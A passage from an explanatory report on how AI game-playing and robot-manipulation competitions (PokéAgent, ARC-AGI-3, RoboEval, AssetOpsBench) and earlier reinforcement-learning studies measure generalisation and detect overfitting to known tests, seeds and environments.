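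This weakens the objection that hand-written programs take too much human work for each new game. It also makes them a more demanding baseline, since researchers could have an AI agent write one for almost any contest. Tsinghua's organisers invent a new game every year, so entering a coding agent in their next live contest would test it on unfamiliar rules and against rivals who can adapt.

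## General AI models against specialist agents in PokéAgent and ARC-AGI-3

Companies train general AI models, like those that wrote game programs for Yang and colleagues, on vast amounts of text and images instead of on one contest's task. An entrant who uses such a model may avoid environment overfitting, because nobody adjusted the model to the contest. But its training data may include strategy guides for the game, and entrants usually connect it to software they wrote for that game. This software, called a harness, can describe the screen in words, store notes, find routes and pass the model's choices to the game.

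Two recent competitions show how much both kinds of help matter. The PokéAgent Challenge used Pokémon, a game series with a huge amount of published advice, while ARC-AGI-3 uses games that its organisers invented and mostly keep private.

### Battles and a race in Pokémon

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 teams took part in the two-track contest at NeurIPS 2025.

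In the battling track, two agents fought with teams of six Pokémon. Each turn, both chose at the same time from about nine actions, and neither could see the details of the other's Pokémon until they came into play. The organisers ranked agents separately for the first generation of Pokémon, with 151 species, and the ninth, with over 1,000. They gave entrants millions of recorded battles and a set of trained agents, but held back several of their strongest agents, which entrants could face only on the leaderboard.

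In the speedrunning track, an agent played *Pokémon Emerald* from the start until it beat the first gym leader, the story's first major opponent. It passed 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while the agent chose its next action, so a slow model lost time even if it made good decisions.

### How specialists won the battles

The top eight teams in each ranking went on to a knockout tournament. PA-Agent won the first-generation final by 50 battles to 28, and FoulPlay won the ninth-generation final by 50 to 14. Teams that had built on the organisers' reinforcement learning agents took 13 of the 16 tournament places. None of the top entries relied on a language model to choose its moves.

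PA-Agent first learned from recordings of human battles. It then went through six rounds of training on battles between its own models, as the share of human data fell from 100% to 10%. Its developers chose its creatures by testing candidate line-ups against more than 50 others and keeping those that won over 60% of the time.

FoulPlay is a search program, like the Flatland planners. It uses a fast Pokémon simulator, written by its author, that groups an attack's possible damage amounts mainly by whether they knock out the target. With fewer cases to consider, the program can look ten or more turns ahead. It guesses the opponent's hidden equipment from statistics on what players use, and rules out options as the battle goes on. For example, a creature that uses a certain class of move cannot be holding an item called an Assault Vest.

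Tree search and reinforcement learning are general techniques, but almost all the knowledge in these two entries was about Pokémon. Neither could play another game without a new simulator or new training data.

The organisers' best reinforcement learning agent would beat a randomly chosen human player on the public battle site about 82% of the time in the first generation and 71% in the ninth. Karten and colleagues consider their strongest agents competitive with top human players, but not superhuman. Language models were further behind. *PokéChamp* (2025), which describes the system behind the organisers' language-model agents, projected that the system would rank between the top 30% and the top 10% of players. The system also used a search program to look ahead.

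The contest's time limits exaggerated the gap, because language models often ran short of time and switched to simpler methods, or ran out and lost. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time, but still describe closing the gap as an open problem.

### How much of the race was specific to Pokémon

Of the 22 teams with valid speedrunning entries, six reached the end. These are some of their times, with the organisers' comparisons:

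| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner tested | | 18 minutes |
| Heatz | Scripts written by a language model, then reinforcement learning | 40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
| Average human player | | 1:22:05 |
| anthonys | Language model with a harness | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest | Language model with a harness | 2:04:29 |
| Organisers' fastest baseline | Gemini 3 Flash with a harness | About 2:24:00 |

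The winner, Heatz, used a language model to prepare a specialist agent. The model divided the route into subgoals and wrote a program for each, revising it when it failed. Heatz then trained neural networks to imitate these programs and improved them with reinforcement learning. The networks acted faster than the programs and found shortcuts, such as avoiding unnecessary fights. As with the coding agents that wrote programs for Tsinghua's games, the procedure is much more general than the agent it produces. It could in principle be repeated for another game, although the finished networks were trained for only one stretch of *Pokémon Emerald*.

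Hamburg PokéRunners gave their agent its exact map coordinates and a list of 38 milestones and places, and rewarded it for Pokémon-specific events such as healing and gaining levels. The team trained several small models for different parts of the route. It tried to reuse what one model had learned when training the others, but even within one game, little transferred beyond very basic navigation.

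The language-model entries needed no training on the game, but their harnesses contained a lot of human knowledge. The anthonys entry split the route into seven phases, each with its own instructions, and used a route finder that read the walkable squares from the game's memory. Deepest let its model see only the parts of the map it had explored, but gave it pictures of buildings it had to find and a guidebook that recommended a starting creature suited to the first gym leader.

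Without a harness, leading models made essentially no progress. General-purpose coding tools such as Claude Code also did poorly because they lost track of where they were in the story. Completion times in this track therefore measure the model and its harness together.

The route was also the same for everyone and known in advance. This is normal in speedrunning, where people practise one route for years, and it suits the task if the aim is a fast run. But the track has no hold-out for testing long-term planning in general. Karten and colleagues argue that Pokémon resists memorisation because players keep inventing strategies, but this applies to battles, not to a fixed route. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a paper on speedrunning by language-model agents, notes that both this track and a follow-up study cover only one game.

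An earlier project shows how a harness can become fitted to a game. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, an independent developer had Gemini play *Pokémon Blue* and changed the harness whenever the model had difficulty. It finished the game in 813 hours. A second run, with the final harness and a newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours. This run was fully autonomous, but the harness already contained solutions to problems from the first run.

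### What a model already knows about Pokémon

In *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025), two Gemini models with no special training for battles won 62% and 71% of 50 battles each, compared with 18% for a player choosing at random. The researchers conclude that the models had absorbed enough of the game's rules to play sensibly. The experiment can't show whether the models relied on this knowledge or worked out good moves from the information on the screen. Changing the creatures' names and shuffling the table of which types beat which would help distinguish the two, much as MineRL's disguise hid the meaning of items.

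A model can know the rules of a game and still play it badly. Karten and colleagues argue that recalling facts about Pokémon is very different from using them over many turns against an opponent. Weaker models sometimes made a small mistake and then a series of worse ones, losing battles they could have won. *Porimon* (2026) describes a language-model agent that gets exact damage figures from a separate calculator, because language models struggle to compute them. More information can also do harm. When the PokéAgent organisers let their speedrunning agent consult wikis, it sometimes applied advice meant for a different version of the game, so they removed its access.

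Karten and colleagues also compared 16 language models' battling scores with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation in the standard scores but only 27% of the variation in battling, so the organisers conclude that battling measures something the other tests don't. The sample is small, though, and the closest benchmark had a fairly high rank correlation with battling (0.77). If the organisers are right, a model's strength at Pokémon is also a poor guide to its strength at other things.

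### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of published advice by using new games, which the ARC Prize Foundation makes in its own game studio (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). An agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The game waits for each action, so how fast the agent thinks doesn't matter. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the agent has learned with new ideas.

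The designers allow only concepts that people hardly need to be taught, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and exclude words, numbers and familiar pictures. They also require each game to differ from the others, and test this by trying to write one program that solves two games. If that program is less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games are probably too similar.

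Before including a game, the foundation had ten members of the public try it, and at least two had to finish every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this test and does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people who are also new to the game. For each level, let h be the middle number of actions among the people who completed it and a the agent's number. As *VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual harness, summarises the rule, the level score cannot exceed 115%:

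s = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

The foundation's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, although its explanation also gives 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

Squaring penalizes wasted actions heavily. In a game with six levels, an agent that solves only the first four, as efficiently as people do, scores 10/21, or 48%. An agent that solves all six but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%.

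### The 2025 preview and the 2026 competition

The foundation tested the format in 2025 with three public and three private games. As *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains, the organisers ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent had eight hours for the three private games and could take up to 96,000 steps in each.

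The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning with a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 12.58% and that over 1,200 people also played and mostly succeeded. The generous step limit suited an agent that learns by trial and error. Under the 2026 formula, an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level, so the same approach would score very low.

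The full benchmark appeared in March 2026 with 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation calls 55 of the hidden games semi-private because it uses them to test commercial models over the internet, and the models' providers could in theory record them. It reserves the other 55 for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so tuning on the public games should help less than if all the games came from one distribution.

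The competition limits computing power and requires entries to run offline, which rules out the leading commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had nine hours on a single graphics processor. It uses a downloadable language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit. The agent tries short sequences of actions to test ideas about a game's rules, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The model's weights do not change in response to the test games, so the agent learns only through what it reads and writes. After six hours, though, one selected submission switches to weights trained by reinforcement learning.

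Frieder's best submission scored 75.56 on the competition's live leaderboard, which is separate from the 25 public games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The two scores come from different rankings, so they don't show that Frieder's entry was better than the winner's.

These teams started with general models but then built systems for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together. The scores are good evidence that a small computer can learn unfamiliar games of this kind, but weaker evidence that the same systems would do well elsewhere.

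### Leading models without the competition's limits

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, the best leading model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Scores rose quickly, partly because of new models and partly because of how testers ran them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. With these two settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

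The foundation now publishes two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while its provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results below, and Faisal gives the December ones:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
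| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the adapter at its maximum reasoning setting. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, and acknowledges that this has not happened.

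The adapter's features are useful in any long task and contain nothing about grids or puzzles, so the large gain from using them is not a sign of overfitting to ARC-AGI-3. The gain suggests that the standard score partly measures how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning.

The competition's 72.56% and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. The leading models run on much more powerful hardware, while the competition's teams could design harnesses for these games. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if spread over the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

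### Public scores and hidden games

*Schema* (2026), another study of ARC-AGI-3 agents, notes that academic researchers generally cannot get access to the hidden games, and many papers therefore report only scores on the public games. The foundation never puts these scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little a high public score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions.

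ARC Prize's separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported results. In July 2026 a harness called Tycho reached 100% on the public games. Its developers had a model write and test a program that implements each game's rules, an approach that could plausibly work on new games too. The page gives no score for Tycho on hidden games, so readers can't tell how much of the result would carry over to them. A different system achieved the high semi-private scores of September.

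The foundation offers one comparison between games. It hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so on this account the harness transferred to TR87 but not to BP35. This shows that transfer was unreliable, although the foundation concludes more broadly that specially built harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

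### Learning in general or skill at small puzzle games

ARC Prize states that agents can't memorise the games because the test set is hidden. This strongly protects against replaying solutions, but a developer could still train a model on millions of artificial games in the same style, which the foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. If the target is learning in general, this is a kind of environment overfitting, because the method would be fitted to these grids and controls.

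The foundation believes something similar happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's correct colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is meant for models without special preparation, but the foundation can't inspect what companies train on. OpenAI was studying the benchmark closely five weeks before GPT-6 Astra's result appeared.

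Even a model with no such preparation has shown its ability only within a narrow format. Like the 2008 polyathlon, ARC-AGI-3 hides the specific tasks, but entrants know what kind of task to expect. Every game has fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite goal. Games are tested for similarity by comparing their solutions, but two games with very different solutions may still reward the same way of exploring a grid. Some of the difficulty is also spatial. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games in text but could not reproduce all of their logic without the grid.

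GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is better evidence of learning than its score alone. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote tools for each game as it played. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. FoulPlay also depends on a simulator written for one game, but its author supplied that before the contest, whereas Astra had to discover the rules from its own actions before it could write anything useful.

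On this evidence, the leading models can learn the rules of small, predictable games at least as efficiently as ordinary people. The foundation says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world and that a near-perfect score does not prove human-level general intelligence. Evidence of broader ability has to come from other domains. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved a long-standing mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. PA-Agent and the networks that won the speedrun have no comparable results outside Pokémon.

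## Public and unpublished test seeds in the 2026 RoboEval robot challenge

The organisers of the 2026 RoboEval Challenge, held at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), told entrants every task and the seeds used for the leaderboard, whereas ARC-AGI-3 keeps most of its games secret. Fifty seeds per task were too few to separate the three leading entries, so the organisers ran all three again on 1,000 unpublished seeds per task. Comparing the two sets of scores gives some idea of how much the public ranking reflected skill, luck or overfitting to the known seeds.

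### Eight tasks for two arms

A simulated two-armed robot has to lift a pot, lift a tray, stack two blocks, put a book on a shelf, pick up a book, pass a rod from hand to hand, close a box and turn two valves. The seed determines where the objects are and which way they face. The policy can use five cameras and the robot's joint positions, but it may not read the objects' exact positions from the simulator.

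Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, introduced the benchmark because two robots with the same success rate can move very differently, one smoothly and the other erratically. The challenge's score, the RoboEval Diagnostic Score (RDS), therefore covers both success and the manner of moving. For each task,

O = 0.7 × success + 0.3 × stages

RDS = O × (0.4 + 0.3 S + 0.2 E + 0.1 C),

where "success" is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task, and "stages" is the average share of intermediate steps it reaches, such as gripping the pot with each hand. S, E and C rate safety, efficiency and coordination from 0 to 1 by comparing measures such as collisions and path length with the median successful human demonstration. A policy that moves better than this median gets no extra credit. The final score is the average over the eight tasks.

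If S, E and C are all 1, the RDS equals O, so scores near the top depend heavily on rare failures, as in the helicopter contests. The winner, Larchenko (2026), reports in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* one failure in 50 attempts at lifting the tray on the official seeds. That failure lowered the score for the task to 0.984 and the overall score by 0.002. The three leaders scored 0.987, 0.986 and 0.987, so one failure in 400 episodes could change their order.

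Teams ran the official evaluator on their own computers and could upload results twice a day. The organisers' website replayed some of the recorded actions to check the scores, which could expose invented results. The rules also forbade choosing a policy because it did well on the published seeds, but the replays could not detect this.

### How the winning policy learned

Larchenko started from π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model, which normally takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Larchenko replaced the instruction with a code for each of the eight tasks and trained one policy for all of them, beginning with the organisers' human demonstrations. When Wang, Ung and colleagues trained the same model on demonstrations alone, it succeeded in 12% to 72% of episodes, depending on the task.

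The next stage was reinforcement learning. In each cycle, one computer ran a recent version of the policy for 2,000 episodes while another trained the network. The training was off-policy, meaning it also used episodes from older versions of the policy. The reward was the RDS, divided among the steps of an episode according to how each step affected the score. For example, shortening the path added no reward on a task where the policy's path was already shorter than the human median.

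The network also learned to predict how well an episode would turn out. Larchenko combined the reward and the predictions in

δ_t = r_t + α (V_{t+1} − V_t),

where r_t is the reward at step t, V_t is the prediction before that step, and α gives less weight to unreliable predictions. If δ_t is positive, the step went better than expected. Adding up the δ values of a step and those after it, with less weight on later ones, gives the step's advantage, A.

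During training, the program picked recorded moments with probability proportional to e^A, where A is the advantage, limited to the range from −2 to 2. The best moments therefore appeared about 55 times as often as the worst. The advantage also determined an input to the network that marked better-than-expected actions. At run time, the program computed an action with and without this mark and exaggerated the difference, which pushed the robot towards the better actions.

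About 20 other settings affected how the finished network was used, including how many possible movements it generated before choosing one and how many actions the robot carried out before the network planned again. Larchenko tuned them during training with Thompson sampling. For each episode, this method randomly draws one plausible estimate of how the settings affect the score and uses the settings that look best under that estimate, so it tries both promising settings and those with little data. In the final entry, the robot carried out 7 actions between plans when passing the rod and 25 when closing the box.

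This procedure reached an RDS of 0.85 in about two days, and the score was still rising, but the demonstrations limited what the policy could discover. Full marks for stacking require the robot to hold both blocks at once. Only one of the 141 demonstrations showed this, and small variations on the other 140 would not lead to it. Larchenko therefore wrote scripts that read the exact object positions and performed each task fully, and used them to generate about 200,000 episodes, some of which were later discarded. The rules allowed this because the submitted policy did not use the hidden positions itself.

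### Tuning on fresh seeds

Larchenko reports using the official seeds only to produce submissions and basing every tuning decision on new random seeds from the same distribution. A change also had to win again on seeds not used to choose it. This second test guarded against the kind of luck that Procgen's best-of-three scoring rewarded. Averaging two versions of the network and searching the settings again raised the score from 0.981 to 0.990, with both scores measured on 500 new episodes per task.

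These precautions protect against overfitting to the 50 official layouts but not to the eight tasks. The challenge resembled Whiteson and colleagues' open method, in which designers can tune on unlimited samples from a known distribution.

*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an earlier version of the learning procedure that had already worked on a different problem. It came first of 62 teams in the LeHome Challenge, a simulated clothes-folding contest, and second in the contest's final on real robots. This is better evidence of generality than most winning methods in these competitions have, although both contests involved two robot arms and the same developer adapted the method each time.

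The trained policies were much less portable. In the clothes-folding simulator, shrinking the camera image in two steps instead of one significantly lowered the success rate, although people can hardly notice the difference. For the real robot, Larchenko removed the advantage input and the choice among possible movements because both depended on information from the simulator. Larchenko also recorded 792 new episodes for further training.

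The RoboEval policy would have similar difficulties outside its eight tasks. It takes no written instructions that could describe a ninth task, and its run-time settings and training scripts are specific to each task. Larchenko noticed that the policy lost some of its ability to recover from mistakes after training on the scripts' clean movements. A new task would need more training, and perhaps a new script, but the learning procedure could stay the same.

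### What 50 and 1,000 seeds can measure

If a policy succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate over n independent episodes is

√(p (1 − p) / n).

Averaging over eight equally difficult tasks divides this by √8, or about 2.8. For a policy that succeeds 99% of the time, the results in percentage points are:

| Seeds per task | One task | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
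| 50 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Near the top of the scale, a change of half a percentage point in the success rate changes RDS by roughly 0.005, several times the gap between the three leaders. Larchenko also found that the score from a 50-seed run varied by about 0.005. Some of this variation remains even with the same policy and seeds, because small numerical differences in the graphics processor's calculations can change the robot's movements.

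The organisers chose the new seeds before running any of the entries, and tested each one exactly as the team had submitted it:

| Entry | RDS, 50 official seeds per task | RDS, 1,000 unpublished seeds per task | Success, unpublished seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larchenko | 0.987 | 0.988 | 99.3% |
| Metric AI Lab | 0.986 | 0.982 | 99.1% |
| LocalModels | 0.987 | 0.978 | 98.9% |

LocalModels trailed the winner by 0.010. Its lower success rate directly accounts for at most 0.004 of that gap, so the rest must come from missed stages or from how the robot moved.

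### Comparing entries on the same seeds

All three entries faced the same 1,000 seeds per task, so the organisers could compare them seed by seed. This removes differences in seed difficulty that affect every entry equally. For example, in about a fifth of the box-closing seeds, the robot touches a cabinet while the simulator is resetting, before the policy acts. An entry that got more of these seeds than another would look less safe because of contact its policy didn't cause.

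Suppose entry A fails on 10 of 1,000 seeds, and entry B fails on the same 10 and 10 others. If we treat their results as separate samples, the success rates differ by 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.54 points, which is not quite convincing. A paired comparison excludes the 10 shared failures and has a standard error of only 0.31 points, so the same difference is more than three standard errors. Pairing would help much less if the two entries failed on unrelated seeds.

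The organisers applied this idea to the RDS, which has no equally simple formula, by using a paired bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a new set of seeds from the ones tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between two entries each time. The middle 95% of these gaps form a confidence interval. None of the three intervals included zero, so the final order is well supported for this distribution of seeds.

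### Noise or overfitting

LocalModels' score fell by 0.009 on the unpublished seeds. The success-rate calculation, used as a rough guide, gives a standard error of about 0.005 for the change, almost all of it from the official run, so the fall is about 1.7 standard errors. A given entry would fall that far by chance about 5% of the time, and at least one of three would about 13% of the time.

Scores are even more likely to fall on the retest because the organisers chose the three leaders, and an entry is more likely to lead if it was lucky on the official seeds. A team's latest valid submission counted, so a team could also stop uploading after an unusually good run. That would inflate its score even if it never adjusted the policy to the seeds.

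Noise and selection could therefore explain the whole fall, but overfitting may also have contributed. Larchenko's table of results lists LocalModels' method as ACT-bimanual but doesn't include how the team tuned it. Whatever the cause, LocalModels' entry did worse than the other two on a much larger test. Larchenko's own entry shows no sign of overfitting to the official seeds, since its score rose slightly.

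The RoboMME Challenge, another robot contest in 2026, also used a separate final test. Its regular leaderboard lists results that participants measure themselves, but the organisers based the contest's ranking on 800 held-out episodes that they ran themselves.

### Eleven scenarios in AssetOpsBench

The AssetOpsBench challenge, a 2025 contest in which language-model agents answered maintenance questions about equipment such as industrial chillers, had far fewer test cases. Teams could improve an agent's planning, its execution of the plan, or both. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public test had 11 pass-or-fail scenarios, each worth about 9.09 points. Four teams tied for first place in planning with 72.73%, or 8 out of 11. The standard error of such a score is about 13 percentage points,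 so even a lead of one or two scenarios would have meant little.

The organisers then used 11 hidden scenarios, mostly variations on the public ones. In the execution track, the public leader fell from 8 correct to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. The rank correlation between the public and hidden scores of 13 teams was −0.13, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores carried no information about hidden performance. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. With only 11 scenarios in each test, chance could also hide real differences between teams.

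The final ranking made limited use of the hidden test. For each track, the organisers calculated

0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × semantic match.

The public test therefore counted twice as much as the hidden one, and the team that had fallen from 8 to 5 still won overall. The semantic match score also ran from 0 to 1, while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second. Third and fourth were 0.001 points apart on the 100-point scale. RoboEval's organisers avoided both problems by ranking the three finalists only on the new seeds and using enough of them.

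### New seeds for the same tasks

RoboEval's unpublished seeds changed only the positions and orientations of the objects. The robot, cameras and eight tasks stayed the same, so a policy that depended on a quirk of the simulated images, as the clothes-folding policy did, could still have scored well. The results show which entry handles these tasks best in this simulator, but not whether any of the three is overfitted if the target is two-armed manipulation in general.

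The organisers compared an earlier version of the benchmark with trials on a real robot, using a different policy. On its project page, RoboEval reports real-robot trials of three tasks, with 25 trials for each variation. As in simulation, performance fell when the variations made a task harder. This suggests that the simulator reproduces some real difficulties, but the trials do not show how the 2026 winner would perform on a real robot.

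Larchenko considers the current tasks nearly saturated and suggests adding unfamiliar visual conditions, distracting objects and disturbances such as nudging an object during the task. *RoboDojo* (2026), another robot benchmark, tests more than changes in layout. It has eight tasks whose instructions are new to the policy, although the training data include the necessary skills in other contexts.

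## Experiments on whether tuning to one domain carries over

Measuring how much the RoboEval entries depended on the challenge's eight tasks requires testing the same methods in a different domain, not just with new seeds. Competitions rarely do this, but researchers have run such controlled experiments since at least 2011.

### An advantage that one environment would hide

Whiteson and colleagues tested their remedy for overfitting with tile coding, a simple way for an agent to store what it learns. Tile coding divides the range of each input, such as a car's position, into cells called tiles, and the agent learns a number for each tile. The programmer normally has to set the range in advance. If eight tiles cover readings from 0 to 8, each tile is one unit wide. If they cover readings from 0 to 800, each tile is 100 units wide, so a car whose readings stay between 0 and 8 never leaves the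 first tile, and the agent can't tell one position from another.

The researchers wrote a version that finds the range automatically. Whenever a reading falls outside the current range, the program stretches the tiles to include it. To keep what the agent has learned, the program gives each new tile the average of the numbers from the old tiles whose centres fall inside it.

They compared three families of agents. The adaptive agents used this version and had no information about the range. The baseline agents used one fixed range, wide enough to cover every possible environment. The "cheater" agents were given the exact range of each environment in advance. All three were tested on random variants of three classic problems: Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. In each variant, the researchers added random disturbances to the movements and scaled, shifted, inverted or distorted the readings,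 so the ranges differed widely.

Each family got the same thorough tuning. The researchers combined seven learning rates, nine values of a setting that controls how far credit for a reward passes back to earlier steps, four numbers of tile layers, four numbers of tiles and three layouts:

7 × 9 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 3,024 configurations.

They ran every configuration once in each of 25 tuning environments, a total of 75,600 runs per family for each problem. They then ran the configuration with the best average in 100 new environments.

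The adaptive agents clearly beat the baseline agents on all three problems and roughly matched the cheaters. No amount of tuning could make the baseline agents competitive, because no single range suited every environment. In the ordinary Mountain Car, by contrast, any designer can look up the range of positions and speeds and give an agent the same knowledge the cheaters had, so the ability to adapt would bring no advantage.

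Whiteson and colleagues admit that they designed the set of environments to favour the adaptive method. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a test on one environment can hide a useful ability, but not that this kind of tile coding is useful in general. The ranking of agents also depended on how scores were combined. When the researchers pooled all three problems, the adaptive agent with the highest average score did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than another adaptive agent.

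### Agents that memorised their training levels

In 2018 several groups measured how much neural-network agents depend on the exact levels they train on. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small mazes. They used 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes for training and others for testing. The best agents reached the maximum reward on their training mazes in every case, but those trained on only ten did badly on new ones, so training scores did not distinguish agents that had learned the game from those that had not.

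To test how much an agent could memorise, the researchers then reversed the value of each object in each training maze with a certain probability, up to one half. At one half, an object's appearance is unrelated to whether it is good, so the agent can do well only by remembering each maze separately. Agents trained on few mazes still came close to the maximum reward. Even agents trained on 10,000 of the hardest mazes earned far more than an untrained agent would.

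Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, which later became one of the 16 public Procgen games, and measured how the gap closes as the number of levels grows. They trained two kinds of network for 256 million steps each and repeated everything five times. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed:

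| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 500 training levels, the two networks score almost the same on those levels but differ by ten points on new ones. A researcher who tested only on the training levels would have concluded that the choice of network hardly mattered.

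The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a second game, a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues still found a large gap with 16,000 levels (99% against 87%), which closed only at about 128,000. In a third, harder game, agents trained on unlimited levels scored higher than agents trained on 1,600, even on the levels they had trained on. The researchers think the extra variety gave the agents easy levels to start from.

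The two studies differ on whether randomness prevents memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. This improved scores on new levels more than the usual techniques against overfitting did, such as altering the images. Zhang and colleagues found that added randomness did not reliably prevent overfitting in their mazes. Both findings can be right, since Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect to vary widely between environments.

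Training on varied levels prepares an agent only for the kind of variation it saw in training. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box whose position depended on the seed. On new seeds, agents trained on 100 seeds averaged about −50, and agents trained on a single seed about −100. When the range of starting positions was widened a hundredfold, the 100-seed agents dropped only to −59. When noise was added to the agents' readings instead, the 100-seed agents fell to −94 and the single-seed agents to −115. The noise removed more than half of the advantage from varied training, although the arm, the ball and the task were the same.

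### Atari scores that depended on the protocol

For much of the 2010s, the standard benchmark for general agents was a collection of about 60 games for the Atari 2600 console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had tested agents on it in so many different ways that comparing their scores could be misleading. Some ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, others only when the game was over. Some reported the agent's performance at the end of training, while others tested the agent regularly and reported the score of its best version, which hides any later collapse in performance and, like Procgen's best-of-three scoring, rewards luck.

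A more basic problem was that the games contained no randomness, so the same buttons pressed at the same moments always produced the same result. To show how a program could exploit this, the researchers tested the Brute, a program that ignores the screen. It records every sequence of actions it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally varies it. In an earlier test, it had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

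Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each time step, the game carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. A memorised sequence soon gets out of step with the game, while an agent that watches the screen can correct itself. The researchers tested the Brute and DQN, an early neural-network method on which Rainbow builds, with and without sticky actions:

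| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN until the researchers added sticky actions. The change reversed the ranking in both games and barely affected DQN.

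Sticky actions detect agents that have memorised button presses, but not necessarily agents that have memorised levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tried them in their mazes and found that they did not always expose overfitting. This is probably because an agent that knows where the good objects are in a familiar maze can still find them after one wrong step. Detecting this kind of memorisation requires testing the agent in new mazes.

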